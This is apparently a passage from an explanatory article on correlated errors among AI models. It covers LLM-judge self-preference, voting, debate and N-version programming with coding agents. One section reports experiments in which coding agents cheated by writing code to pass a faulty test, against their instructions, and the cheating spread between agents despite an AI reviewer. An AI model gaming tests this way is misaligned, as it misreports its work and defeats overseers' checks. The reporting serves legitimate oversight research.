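All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other models did, by 1.22 places on average. The bias ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 placed its own answers above 99.4% of rival answers, but its bias was a below-average 0.97 places because the other judges also ranked it first overall. Showing the judges who had written each answer reduced the average bias slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15 on the questions used for that test. The bias therefore doesn't seem to depend on seeing a model's name, and hiding the names doesn't remove it.

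The measure doesn't show which model was right. A model may rank its own answer highly for its style, or because it rates the medical claims in it as correct, whether or not they are. Physicians had not finished reviewing the answers for Ansari and colleagues, so there was no outside standard to check the rankings against.

A panel dilutes self-preference, but the bias may still affect a close ranking. With eight judges, a model's own vote improves its average rank by one-eighth of its bias toward itself, or about 0.37 places for GPT-5.6 Sol. That model came fourth overall, 0.09 places ahead of Claude Sonnet 5, but would fall behind Sonnet if each model's own vote were left out.

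### Preference for similar models

Leaving out a model's vote on its own answers doesn't help if other judges favour those answers for the same reasons. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges favour answers from their own model family, using older open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families. The judges compared pairs of answers to 194 prompts, seeing each pair in both orders.

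Awuni and colleagues tested whether judges favor their own model family by comparing the support that the same answers received from different judges. All four families got more support from their own judge than from the others, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Accounting for human ratings of quality, on the smaller set of pairs that had them, did not reduce the effect. The obvious measure, which compares a judge's support for its own family with its support for others, made Qwen look strongly biased and Yi not at all, but those scores mostly tracked the quality of each family's answers.

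Judges may prefer text from their own family partly because the wording is familiar. They predicted such text more easily, giving each token (a word or part of one) about twice the probability on average. Once the researchers accounted for this, the statistical effect of shared family fell by 61%. They caution that this doesn't prove familiarity caused the preference, since something else could make a text both more predictable and better liked.

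In 18.5% of comparisons, a panel with one judge from the same model family as one of the candidates gave a different outcome from a panel with one judge from each family. These judges also changed their choice 55% of the time when the two answers swapped places.

Judges can favour a similar model even when it comes from another family. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel, Strüber and colleagues measured how similar two models are by their answers to multiple-choice questions. Raw agreement rates would make any two accurate models look alike. Error correlation avoids this, but it counts two models as failing together even if they choose different wrong answers, and it doesn't account for the models' confidence.

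Their measure, called CAPA, starts with the probability that the two models would choose the same option if each picked at random according to the probabilities it assigns. If p₁(o) and p₂(o) are the probabilities that the models give to option o, the observed agreement is

c_obs = average over questions of Σ p₁(o)·p₂(o)

The second step is to work out how much agreement chance would produce. Let a₁ and a₂ be the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct option. If every question has n options and the models spread the rest of their probability evenly over the wrong ones, then

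c_exp = a₁·a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(n − 1)

CAPA is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that was possible:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

κ is 0 for models that agree only as often as their accuracy predicts, and 1 for models that always agree. For example, two models that are always certain of their choice and are each right on 80% of four-option questions would agree by chance on about 65% of them (0.64 + 0.04/3). If they choose the same option 80% of the time, κ is about 0.42.

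Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 models to 8,707 exam-style questions, without giving the judges reference answers. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 51%, so the judge had ranked the less accurate model higher.

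Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself. After controlling for the accuracy of the graded models, the correlation between similarity and score was still between 0.35 and 0.65. This pattern can arise without a preference for a particular style, because a judge will mark a false claim as correct if it would make the same mistake, and this happens more often with models whose mistakes resemble its own. The result is only a correlation because nobody has a good way to make one model less similar to another without also changing its capability.

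In the same study, Goel and colleagues found that models become more similar as they become more capable. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. The more accurate the group, the more alike its members' mistakes were, even after CAPA adjusted for the agreement that higher accuracy produces. If that continues, judges from other companies will become more capable, but they may be less likely to detect the author model's mistakes.

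## Several models answering the same question, separately or in discussion

A developer can avoid the biases of judges by having several models solve the same problem from scratch and comparing only their final answers. The models may still agree on a wrong answer, either because they learned the same mistakes in training or because they saw each other's responses.

### Voting over one model's answers

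In the simplest version, a developer runs a single model several times on the same question and takes the most common final answer, a method called self-consistency. Random errors tend to produce different wrong answers, so the right answer can win without a majority. If a model reaches it in 40% of runs and the other 60% are spread over many wrong answers, the right answer will usually win. But if those 60% all end in the same wrong answer, extra runs make that answer more likely to win.

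*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared single answers with a vote over five answers. Voting raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on arithmetic from 81.4% to 99.0%, but only from 78.7% to 79.4% on questions about professional medicine. Qwen's arithmetic errors were apparently random, while its medical errors mostly recurred. Voting helped Llama-3.1-8B more on the same medical questions, raising its accuracy by 7.6 points.

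### Agreement between different models

Using different models might remove some of the errors that one model repeats. In the Model Council mode of Microsoft's Researcher agent, which is still in an early-access programme, GPT and Claude research the same question at the same time. Microsoft says the mode keeps both full reports and adds a summary of where they agree, where they diverge and what each contributes. The user then picks one report or combines them. There is no vote, and two reports that disagree couldn't produce a majority. A claim that appears in both may still be wrong, for instance if both models read the same mistaken web page.

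Voting needs short answers that a program can compare. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) tested it on seven benchmarks. Qwen3-235B wrote 12 candidate solutions to each problem. The voting panel was four models from different developers (Qwen3-235B itself, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5). Each solved the problem once, without seeing the candidates or the other models' work. The method picks the candidate whose answer matches those of the most panel members. Every method in the table chose from the same 12 candidates, so their results differ only because of how they chose.

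| Benchmark (problems) | Qwen's most common answer | Highest score from a single model | Panel's choice | At least one candidate right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (30) | 36.7% | 30.0% | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| AIME 2025 (30) | 33.3% | 33.3% | 40.0% | 43.3% |
| MATH-500 (500) | 95.2% | 93.2% | 96.6% | 98.6% |
| OlympiadBench (674) | 65.4% | 62.2% | 72.6% | 79.1% |
| GPQA (198) | 33.3% | 26.3% | 35.9% | 53.0% |
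| MMLU-Pro (1,000) | 43.8% | 43.9% | 46.2% | 48.9% |
| GSM8K (1,319) | 96.7% | 95.9% | 97.2% | 97.9% |

GPQA covers graduate-level science, MMLU-Pro covers many subjects, and the other benchmarks cover maths. The 20-point gain on AIME 2024, a competition for American school pupils, means six more problems solved out of 30. The gain on OlympiadBench is smaller in percentage points but represents almost 50 more problems solved, so it is better evidence. Having a model score the candidates from 0 to 10 usually did worse than choosing Qwen's most common answer.

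The panel may have done better because its other members were different from Qwen or because some of them were better at the problems. When the four models answered AIME 2024 directly, their vote was right 70% of the time. Accuracy fell to 50% without Claude or Kimi and rose to 77% without Qwen or DeepSeek. Qwen therefore lowered the panel's accuracy, and part of the gain over Qwen's own vote probably came from adding stronger solvers.

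Liu also ran a fairer test, comparing groups of different models with the same number of answers from a single model. The single-model results were averaged over all four models so that individual answers were, on average, equally accurate in both groups. The mixed groups scored 12.5 to 16.7 points higher on AIME 2024, but the difference ranged from −0.8 to 3.6 points on AIME 2025 and GPQA. The clearest evidence that the differences between models helped therefore comes from AIME 2024, a single set of 30 problems.

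The error correlations support this, averaging 0.68 between repeated answers from one model, 0.52 between Qwen models of different sizes and 0.47 between models from different developers. By the formula for effective votes, answers with a correlation of 0.68 are worth at most about 1.5 independent answers, however many are collected. That fits the AIME 2024 results, where the accuracy of Qwen's vote had mostly levelled off by eight answers and reached only 43.3% with 32.

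### The shared-error floor

Agreement within a panel can also indicate which answers to trust. On MATH-500, all four models agreed on 85% of the problems, and 99.5% of those answers were right. But only 76.9% of the unanimous answers were right on GPQA, and 70.2% on MMLU-Pro. Liu calls the rate at which every model gives the same wrong answer the shared-error floor. It extends the false-agreement rate to more than two models, and no rule based on agreement can reduce it.

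The formula for it depends on four numbers. M is the number of models, a is their average accuracy, ρ is the error correlation, and s is the chance that a model, when it is wrong, gives the one wrong answer that the others also tend to give. It assumes that each problem has a difficulty that affects all the models alike, and that difficulty varies more between problems when ρ is high. Then

Floor = sᴹ × Π ((1 − a)k + j) / (k + j), multiplied over j = 0 to M − 1, where k = 1/ρ − 1

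The product is the chance that every model is wrong, and sᴹ is the chance that they all then choose the common wrong answer. For three models with an accuracy of 0.7 and an error correlation of 0.3, k is about 2.33. The first factor is 0.30, the chance that any one model is wrong. If that model fails, the problem is probably hard, so the chance that the second also fails is 0.51. After two failures, the chance that the third fails is 0.62. Multiplying these factors shows that all three models are wrong on about 9.5% of problems, compared with 2.7% if their errors were independent.

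If an erring model picks the common wrong answer half the time, s³ is 1/8 and the floor is about 1.2%. If only one wrong answer is possible, s is 1 and the floor is the full 9.5%. The table extends the calculation to other panel sizes.

| Models | Floor if s = 0.5 | Floor if s = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.8% | 15.3% |
| 3 | 1.2% | 9.5% |
| 6 | 0.06% | 3.8% |

Adding models therefore helps far more when their wrong answers scatter.

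Liu measured a floor of zero on both AIME sets, 0.4% on MATH-500, 3.0% on GPQA and 14.3% on MMLU-Pro. The paper describes the floor as near zero on competition maths, but on OlympiadBench it was 4.0%, higher than on GPQA. Where several wrong answers are popular, as on MMLU-Pro, the formula raises each popular answer's share to the power M and adds the results, instead of using sᴹ. This lowered the predicted floor on MMLU-Pro from 41.1% to 15.5%, close to the measured 14.3%.

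Some of these shared errors may come from the grading. Liu found six GPQA questions on which all four models gave the same answer and were marked wrong. On two of them, the answer was right but in the wrong format. On a third, the models gave the energy per mole, while the answer key gave it per gram. Others were real shared mistakes. On a question about a particle accelerator, for example, all four models made the same simplifying assumption and arrived at 2,500 revolutions instead of 3,536.

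The overall scores are also suspiciously low. The panel scored 45.8% on MMLU-Pro, but one of its members, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 85% alone on a sample from the same benchmark (Chen, 2026, *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*). The instructions or the grading may have caused many right answers to be marked wrong, in which case the 14.3% floor is probably too high.

Chen's figures may have a similar problem. All 67 models in that study missed the same 17 of 330 problems from MATH-500. But in Liu's study, Qwen solved all but seven of the benchmark's 500 problems at least once in 12 attempts. Unless Liu's grading was too lenient, Qwen must have solved at least ten of the 17.

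### Why the nine judges gained less

Kohli's panel of nine judges barely beat its best member on one dataset and did worse on the others. Error correlation doesn't explain why Liu's panel looks so much better, because the errors in Liu's panel were more correlated (0.47 on average, against 0.39 for Kohli's judges on language inference).

One likely reason is the number of possible wrong answers. Kohli's judges chose among two or three labels, so their mistakes often coincided. A wrong answer to a competition problem can be almost any number. In the worked example, if only one wrong answer exists, a majority of three models is right 73% of the time, three points better than each model alone. With s at 0.5, Liu's method predicts 86%, but it assumes that a three-way tie always goes to the right answer. If the developer picks among the tied answers at random, accuracy is about 77%.

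Multiple-choice options can make one kind of shared failure, in which every model is wrong, less common. Chen gave a large group of models the same 79 GPQA questions with and without the options. With them, at least one model was right on nearly every question. Without them, every model was wrong on ten of the 79, or 12.7%. When dozens of models choose from four options, at least one will usually pick the right letter, even by chance. Open questions are harder, but models that fail on them may give different wrong answers, and the developer can see from the disagreement that something is wrong.

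Solving may also be a better test than grading, because someone else's reasoning can't mislead the solver. Liu's results fit this, since scoring the candidates did so badly, but the comparison used only one model for scoring and four for solving. A fairer comparison would have the same four models score the candidates.

The choice of baseline may matter most. Kohli compared the panel with its best member, while Liu compared it with repeated answers from Qwen. Liu acknowledges that the panel's vote does not beat its strongest member when the members differ greatly in ability. In a group of three, two weaker models can outvote a stronger one. Chen tried all 455 groups of three from 15 models, and on the harder questions a majority vote averaged ten points below the group's best member.

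*Learning to Trust the Crowd* (Kallem, 2026) gives a similar example with three small models. A program trained on their answers to predict which one was right beat the best model by 4.6 points and a majority vote by 8.1. The vote was therefore 3.5 points worse than the best model alone. Reporting only the 8.1-point gain would have made combining the models look almost twice as useful as it was. Training the program also took about 3,200 questions with known answers, which a developer could at least use to find out which model is best.

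### One strong model or several different ones

If a developer knows which model is strongest, it may be better to run that one repeatedly than to mix in others. Researchers have argued over this for Mixture-of-Agents, a method in which several models write answers and another model, the aggregator, combines them into a new one. Unlike voting, the method works for essays and other tasks without short answers to count. *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*, the original 2024 paper, reported that a combination of open models outperformed GPT-4o on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a GPT-4 judge compares each answer with a reference answer.

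Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, repeated the test with the same six models and then with six answers from the best of them, WizardLM. On its own, WizardLM won 53.1% of comparisons. The mixture won 59.1% and the six WizardLM answers won 65.7%, both with the same aggregator and with one round of answers followed by one of combining. With an extra round, the original mixture had scored 65.1%, so mixing could nearly match the six WizardLM answers by using more computation.

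On three other benchmarks, Li and colleagues tried 13 mixtures of models that specialized in general knowledge, code or maths. Repeated answers from the right specialist beat every mixture on every benchmark. The researchers then varied the models and the randomness of their answers. Increasing the models' average accuracy by one standard deviation raised the final score by 2.6 to 4.7 points, while the same increase in the variety of their answers raised it by 1.4 to 2.8 points. Although variety helped, adding a weaker model to get it often lowered the score overall.

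Combining different models that are about equally good has had mixed results. When Chen did this, three models beat three answers from the best one by an average of 2.7 points. The different models' errors had a correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.80 for the repeated answers. On MATH-500 the gain was 2.0 points and could have been due to chance. In one case that Li and colleagues had tested earlier, Llama and Qwen models with almost the same accuracy scored 70.7% together, while six Llama answers scored 71.3%.

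Gains can be larger on some tasks. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) reports that a mixture of eight agents beat eight copies of the best single model by 14.28 points on formal logic. The models also have to differ in practice. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro behaved so similarly that combining them gave little gain. Adding a specially trained open model with about the same accuracy but different errors gave a gain more than four times as large.

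*When Agents Disagree* (2026) argues that mixing models helps only if the method for choosing among their answers is good enough, and hurts otherwise. In its experiments, merged answers lost to a single model's answer more than 80% of the time, while having a judge pick one answer worked much better. A developer who has comparable models and a reliable way to choose should probably mix them. Otherwise, sampling the strongest model several times is safer.

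### Debate and plain voting

In all these votes, the models err together only because of what they share, such as their training data or the difficulty of the question. Keeping the models apart doesn't remove this dependence from common origin. Models can also become dependent through contact, when one sees another's answer. Contact can spread a mistake between models with nothing in common, but a developer can prevent this by keeping the models' work separate.

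Some developers deliberately let models communicate, hoping they will correct each other. In a debate, each model answers the question, reads the others' answers and revises its own, usually for several rounds before a final vote. Choi and colleagues tested debates among five copies of the same model. The table shows average accuracy over seven benchmarks when every copy could see all the others' answers.

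| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Five answers and a vote | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Debate for two rounds, then a vote | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Debate for five rounds, then a vote | 70.5% | 67.6% |

Voting without discussion did best for both models. For Qwen, the whole gap came from arithmetic, where voting scored 99% and two-round debate scored 76%. On the other six benchmarks, the two methods were nearly equal, at 73.2% for voting and 73.4% for debate. For Llama, debate still scored about 2.5 points lower on those six. Debate did better in some cases, such as medical questions where each copy played a different role, like doctor or psychologist.

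Choi and colleagues explain the general result with a simple model of how an agent changes its mind. The agent treats each answer it reads as a vote and adds it to a running count. This works like a classic urn puzzle, in which someone draws a ball at random from an urn of three white balls and two black ones, then puts it back with another of the same colour. The share of white balls becomes 4/6 with probability 3/5 or 3/6 with probability 2/5, so on average it stays at 3/5. After many draws the urn may end up almost entirely one colour, but the average share of white is still 3/5. In the same way, a debate can bring the agents into agreement without making them more likely to be right.

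The argument assumes that a right answer is no more persuasive than a wrong one. To show how much would change if it were, the researchers artificially stopped any copy that had found the right answer from abandoning it. Average accuracy for Qwen rose to about 83%, well above the accuracy of voting. No real system can do this without knowing the right answer, but models that recognise a good argument would come closer to that result.

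There is some evidence that discussion helps models correct their answers. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) separated the answers models changed because of a peer from those they would have changed anyway on a second look. When at least one peer was right, models switched to a right answer more often than to a wrong one. But showing models their peers' full reasoning used 57% more tokens than showing only their positions, and the majority vote was right 77.35% of the time either way.

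Debate does most harm when the majority starts out wrong. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) compared groups that debated with groups whose members reconsidered their answers alone. When the initial majority was wrong, debating groups of Qwen or Llama models unanimously settled on that wrong answer 76% of the time. Without communication, Qwen groups did so 54% of the time and Llama groups 43%. Common origin was therefore enough to produce a unanimous wrong answer in about half of these cases, and debate added another 22 to 33 percentage points.

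*Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) offers an explanation for why only some studies favour discussion. In its mathematical model, the result depends on how accurate the agents are alone and how often they keep quiet when they disagree. If they speak up often enough, discussion can beat voting even when the majority starts out wrong. Developers can check this in their own systems by recording each model's answer before it sees any others.

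### How cheating spreads between agents

Agents that work as a team often see one another's code and whether the system accepted it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether cheating can spread this way, in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the tests and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete. An agent cheated if its code passed the faulty test, for example by returning the wrong value the test expected.

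When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' earlier code. When the record contained a cheat marked as accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. A single accepted cheat also made other models cheat more often. GPT-4.1's rate rose from 9% to 86%, and GPT-5.6 Terra's rose from 17% to 58%.

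Agents learned a method from the cheat, but they also seem to have taken the label as permission. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record included a line about an audit reversing the acceptance. Even among agents with no example to copy, 30 of 68 cheated after reading that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, compared with 4 of 68 that had not read this.

In an experiment by Vaid, catching a cheat did not stop it from spreading. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, an excellent result by the usual measures. Yet of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, 59 also cheated. A developer who uses one model to check another should probably also keep rejected work away from other agents, though Vaid did not test whether that would help.

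To test how far cheating could spread from one agent, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see six neighbours' unlabelled code. One planted agent in each network always cheated. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The agents all ran on the same model, but that can't easily explain the difference, because it would have made them about equally likely to cheat anywhere in the network. The effect depended on the task. On the first problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds, while on a second problem none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

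Warnings from honest agents helped, especially if they came early. In the networks, they kept cheating on the first problem to 12%. In small teams, after a warning in the group chat, 20% of agents cheated if the record had not labelled the cheat, but 82% did if the record had already marked it as accepted. Vaid suggests that a system should accept code only after it passes tests hidden from the agents, so that they can't tailor their code to the tests.

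A fresh context also reduced the effect of having seen an accepted cheat. Agents that had seen one and stayed in the same conversation cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the corresponding rates were 39% and 32%.

Most of these experiments used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and began with a cheat the researcher had planted, so they don't show how often cheating starts in real teams. Models also differ greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so a model that resists in one setting may not resist in another.

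## Several programs written from one specification

Developers can also have several models write the same program. This method is called N-version programming. Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed it in 1978 as a software equivalent of a common hardware practice, in which engineers install three copies of a component so that if one breaks, the system can use the output of the other two. Copies of a program all have the same bugs, so in N-version programming separate teams write the program from one specification, the document that describes what it must do. All the versions run on every input, and the system uses the output that most of them give. The comparison has to continue for as long as the programs are in use, because two programs may give the same output on a thousand inputs and different outputs on the next.

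If three versions each fail on one input in 1,000, and their failures are independent, then a majority of them will fail on about three inputs in a million, according to the formula in Condorcet's jury theorem.

Engineers used this method in the 1980s. On the Airbus A310, two separately written programs controlled the slats and flaps on the wings, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed. Swedish State Railways ran two programs to control signals around Gothenburg and turned the signals red when the results didn't match. Few others could justify the expense, because each extra version cost about as much as the first. Language models have made extra versions cheap, and people have started experimenting with the method again, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026).

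### The Knight and Leveson experiment

The case for N-version programming depended on the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had students at two American universities write 27 versions of a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program reads up to 100 radar points, checks 15 mostly geometric conditions, and decides whether to launch an interceptor. One condition, for example, depends on whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius.

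The students could use any reference book but could not discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that no single set would filter out common faults. All 27 versions then ran on the same million random inputs. A version failed on an input if any of its 241 outputs differed from those of a reference program, which had already been through several million tests.

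Most of the versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. Knight and Leveson then used each version's failure rate, pᵢ, to work out how often failures would coincide by chance:

P₀ = Π (1 − pᵢ)

P₁ = P₀ × Σ pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)

P = 1 − P₀ − P₁

Here P₀ is the chance that no version fails on an input, P₁ the chance that exactly one does, and P the chance that at least two do. If at least two versions fail on K of n inputs, then

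z = (K − nP) / √(nP(1 − P))

measures how far K is from what independence predicts. A value above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% confidence level. At least two versions failed on 1,255 inputs, which gives a z of 100.51. The published failure rates imply that chance alone would have produced about 126 such inputs, a tenth as many. On two inputs, eight versions failed together.

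About half of the 45 faults involved more than one version. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which isn't true when a computer rounds the numbers. Others checked whether three points lie on a straight line but forgot one of the possible orders of the points. This mistake caused 231 failures in one version and 37 in another, and the version with 231 failed every time the other did. The shared faults involved students from both universities, so they didn't come from a single teacher or classroom.

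### Objections and replies

Avizienis and several of his former students objected that the programmers were students, the problem was small, 200 tests were too few, and nobody had imposed a strict development method. They also said their own experiments at UCLA had found very few identical faults.

Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), pointed out that the UCLA group had counted identical faults but not tested whether failures were independent. Two programs with different faults can still fail on the same input, and a vote compares only their outputs. Knight and Leveson noted that their versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, compared with 27% in one UCLA experiment, although that experiment may have used unusually difficult inputs. A later NASA-led study of 20 programs, whose team included one of the critics, also rejected independence.

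The replies deal with most of the objections, but the choice of problem may have mattered. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, notes that the anti-missile program often combines conditions with a logical OR, which is true if any one of them is true. A mistake in one condition then has no effect while another condition is true. Unrelated errors in different versions therefore tend to show up on the same inputs, those where every other condition is false. Bishop estimates that this could make coincident failures ten or a hundred times more common, so the program may be close to a worst case. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the NASA programs had few places where an error could be masked in this way and still failed together.

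Voting still helps when versions fail together more often than chance predicts. When Knight and Leveson combined their versions in groups of three, a majority failed on about 40 inputs in a million, compared with about 700 for the average single version. If the versions had failed independently at the same rates, a majority would have failed on about one in a million. Voting therefore reduced failures about 18-fold, a large gain but far smaller than independence would have given. The gain varies between projects. Bishop reports that for the NASA programs, voting in groups of three reduced failures only fourfold.

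### Why separate teams fail on the same inputs

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed mathematically that programs can fail together even if their authors never communicate. Imagine every program that programmers might write for a specification, and let θ(x) be the share of them that fail on input x. If two teams work separately, the chance that both their programs fail on x is θ(x)². Averaged over all the inputs that the programs meet in use, this becomes

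P(both fail) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

If the programs failed independently, the probability that both fail on the same input would be just the squared mean. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, which is very unlikely for a real program. Eckhardt and Lee compare this to two coins that each come up tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. Neither coin affects the other, but if someone picks the condition at random, both come up tails 26% of the time, rather than the 25% expected under independence. Seeing one tail makes the second condition more likely, which raises the chance that the other coin is also tails.

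Voting can therefore be very effective or useless at the same average failure rate. In each row of this made-up example, a single version fails on 0.5% of inputs, all of them hard ones.

| Share of inputs that are hard | Share of programs that fail on a hard input | Failure rate of a three-version vote |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.5% | 0.0075% |
| 5% | 10% | 0.14% |
| 1% | 50% | 0.50% |
| 0.625% | 80% | 0.56% |

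As Condorcet's theorem implies, adding versions helps only on inputs that most programs get right. Eckhardt and Lee analyzed a milder case in which no input caused more than 10% of programs to fail. Using five versions reduced failures about a hundredfold, but the reduction would have been more than 100,000-fold if failures were independent. Getting below one failure in a billion took 17 versions, instead of the five needed under independence.

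Teams might do better if they found different inputs hard. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) describes a later version of the theory in which each development method has its own θ. The covariance between the two methods' difficulties then replaces the variance. If the inputs that are hard for method A are easy for method B, the covariance is negative, and the programs fail together less often than they would by chance. Using different programming languages, or models from different developers, is an attempt to achieve this.

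### Faults in the specification

An ambiguous specification can make every version fail on the same input. Suppose a company wants its billing program to charge a late fee after 30 working days, but the specification says only "30 days". If every team counts calendar days, all the versions charge the fee too early and the vote is unanimous. On the affected inputs, θ is 1, so adding versions will not help. A reviewer who compares the code with the specification will probably miss the problem too, because the code matches the text.

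Ambiguity does less damage when the teams interpret it differently, because their programs then disagree and someone can investigate. In a European project that Bishop describes, three teams wrote a simple safety program for a nuclear reactor. All the faults the researchers found by comparing the finished programs came from gaps and ambiguities in the specification. Five of these faults appeared in only one program, and two appeared in two programs.

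Ordinary testing tends to miss faults that come from the specification. In another reactor experiment, 12 of the 104 faults were of this kind. By the end of acceptance testing, 84 of the other 92 faults were gone but only two of the 12 specification faults were, so specification faults made up ten of the 18 that remained. Later projects reduced the problem by sending every team a correction whenever one team found a mistake in the specification.

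Keeping teams apart can also make specification faults harder to find. Littlewood and colleagues report that Boeing decided against developing separate software versions for its 777 aircraft because doing so would have restricted communication between software and system engineers. Boeing considered that communication an important defence against errors in the requirements.

### The experiment repeated with coding agents

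Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the Knight and Leveson experiment with AI agents in place of students (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). They used five coding agents, including Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, with 23 models between them. Each model wrote the program in Pascal, Python and Rust, making 69 combinations of agent, model and language. The agents received the original specification and 15 worked examples, but no suggestions about algorithms.

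Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed a 200-test screening like the one used for the students' programs. Most of the others produced no usable program or crashed. The 48 versions then ran on a million random inputs. The table compares them with the students' programs, although the two studies used different reference programs and random inputs.

| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Versions | 27 | 48 |
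| Versions that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Failures of the worst version, per million inputs | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Failures of the average version | about 700 | 387.44 |
| Failures of the average three-version vote | about 40 | 130.99 |
| Inputs on which at least two versions failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected if failures were independent | about 126 | 115.36 |

The agents' failures were clearly not independent either (z = 29.20), but voting cut the average number of failures by about two-thirds. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 (68%) never failed, compared with 56% of the single versions.

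The average agent wrote a more reliable program than the average student, but voting helped the agents less, apparently because many of their versions failed on the same inputs. Ron and colleagues' totals fit exactly if 18 of the 48 agent versions failed on the same 419 inputs and two others failed together on ten more. Any group of three with at least two of those 18 versions would then fail on all 419 inputs. There are 5,406 such groups, and they would account for nearly all the failures that remain after voting. Among the students, the most widespread fault appeared in only four of 27 versions. The count of 429 coincident failures understates the problem, because it includes each input once, whether two versions fail on it or 18 do.

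The 419 failures seem to come from two similar conditions, numbers 9 and 14 in the specification. Both test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. If the points form an obtuse triangle, the smallest circle that contains them has the longest side as its diameter. Many of the programs used the circle that passes through all three points instead. That circle is larger, so these programs could report that the points didn't fit when they did.

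Two other conditions, 3 and 10, involve angles, but the specification doesn't say whether to compare the angle inside the three points or the one outside. The two methods are mathematically equivalent, but the supplied comparison function has limited precision and can give different results in borderline cases. Some of the programs written by a Gemini model failed because they used a different method from the reference program.

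Weaknesses in the specification seem to explain fewer of the errors than Ron and colleagues claim. The text about the angles is ambiguous, but the mistake about the circle is one of geometry. Knight and Leveson likewise thought that none of the students' shared faults came from the specification, which an earlier project had helped to correct. A clearer description of the circle might still have helped, since a developer can add a warning wherever several versions go wrong.

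Changing the language or the agent made little difference. Among pairs of versions that both had failures, 55% of those in different languages failed on exactly the same inputs, as did 55% of those from different agents and 65% of those from the same agent. Someone who misunderstands the geometry will misunderstand it in any language, and the same is probably true of a model. Since each model wrote up to three versions, the 18 versions with the shared fault may have come from far fewer than 18 models.

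### Voting or choosing the best version

A developer who could identify one of the 27 perfect versions would not need to vote, but the 200 acceptance tests could not single one out. All 48 versions passed them, and a fault that affects 419 inputs in a million has a 92% chance of going undetected in 200 random tests. Codex would have been the right agent to choose, because none of its 11 admitted programs failed, but the developer would have learned this only from a million tests with known answers.

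Most of the benefit of voting in this experiment came from outvoting one bad program. The worst version caused more than half of all the failures, and the others averaged about 173 failures per million. Voting reduced the average to 131, only somewhat better than leaving out the worst version. That version had only about a 12% chance of passing its 200 tests, so slightly longer testing would probably have removed it.

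Multiple versions could also help a developer find bugs before release. Comparing their outputs on ten thousand random inputs would have had about a 98% chance of exposing the circle fault, without the developer knowing the correct outputs in advance. The 18 faulty versions would have produced different outputs from most of the others, and a person could have worked out which were right. The developer could then have corrected the program and the specification and used a single version. Comparing versions still can't expose a fault that they all share.

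A larger vote would also have solved this problem, since only 18 of the 48 programs had the fault. But with five versions instead of three, the circle fault would still have caused about 111 failures per million on average. When nearly 40% of the available programs share a fault, small groups will often contain a faulty majority.

### Twelve models and 224 problems

One anti-missile program can't show how voting works on other tasks. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) used 224 programming-contest problems of moderate difficulty. Twelve models, including GPT-4.1-mini, Claude 4.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-v3.2, wrote programs in five languages with three kinds of prompt. The researchers discarded the 41% of programs that failed any of three basic tests. They ran the rest on about 30 more tests per problem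 on average, and counted a program, or a vote, as reliable only if it passed all of them.

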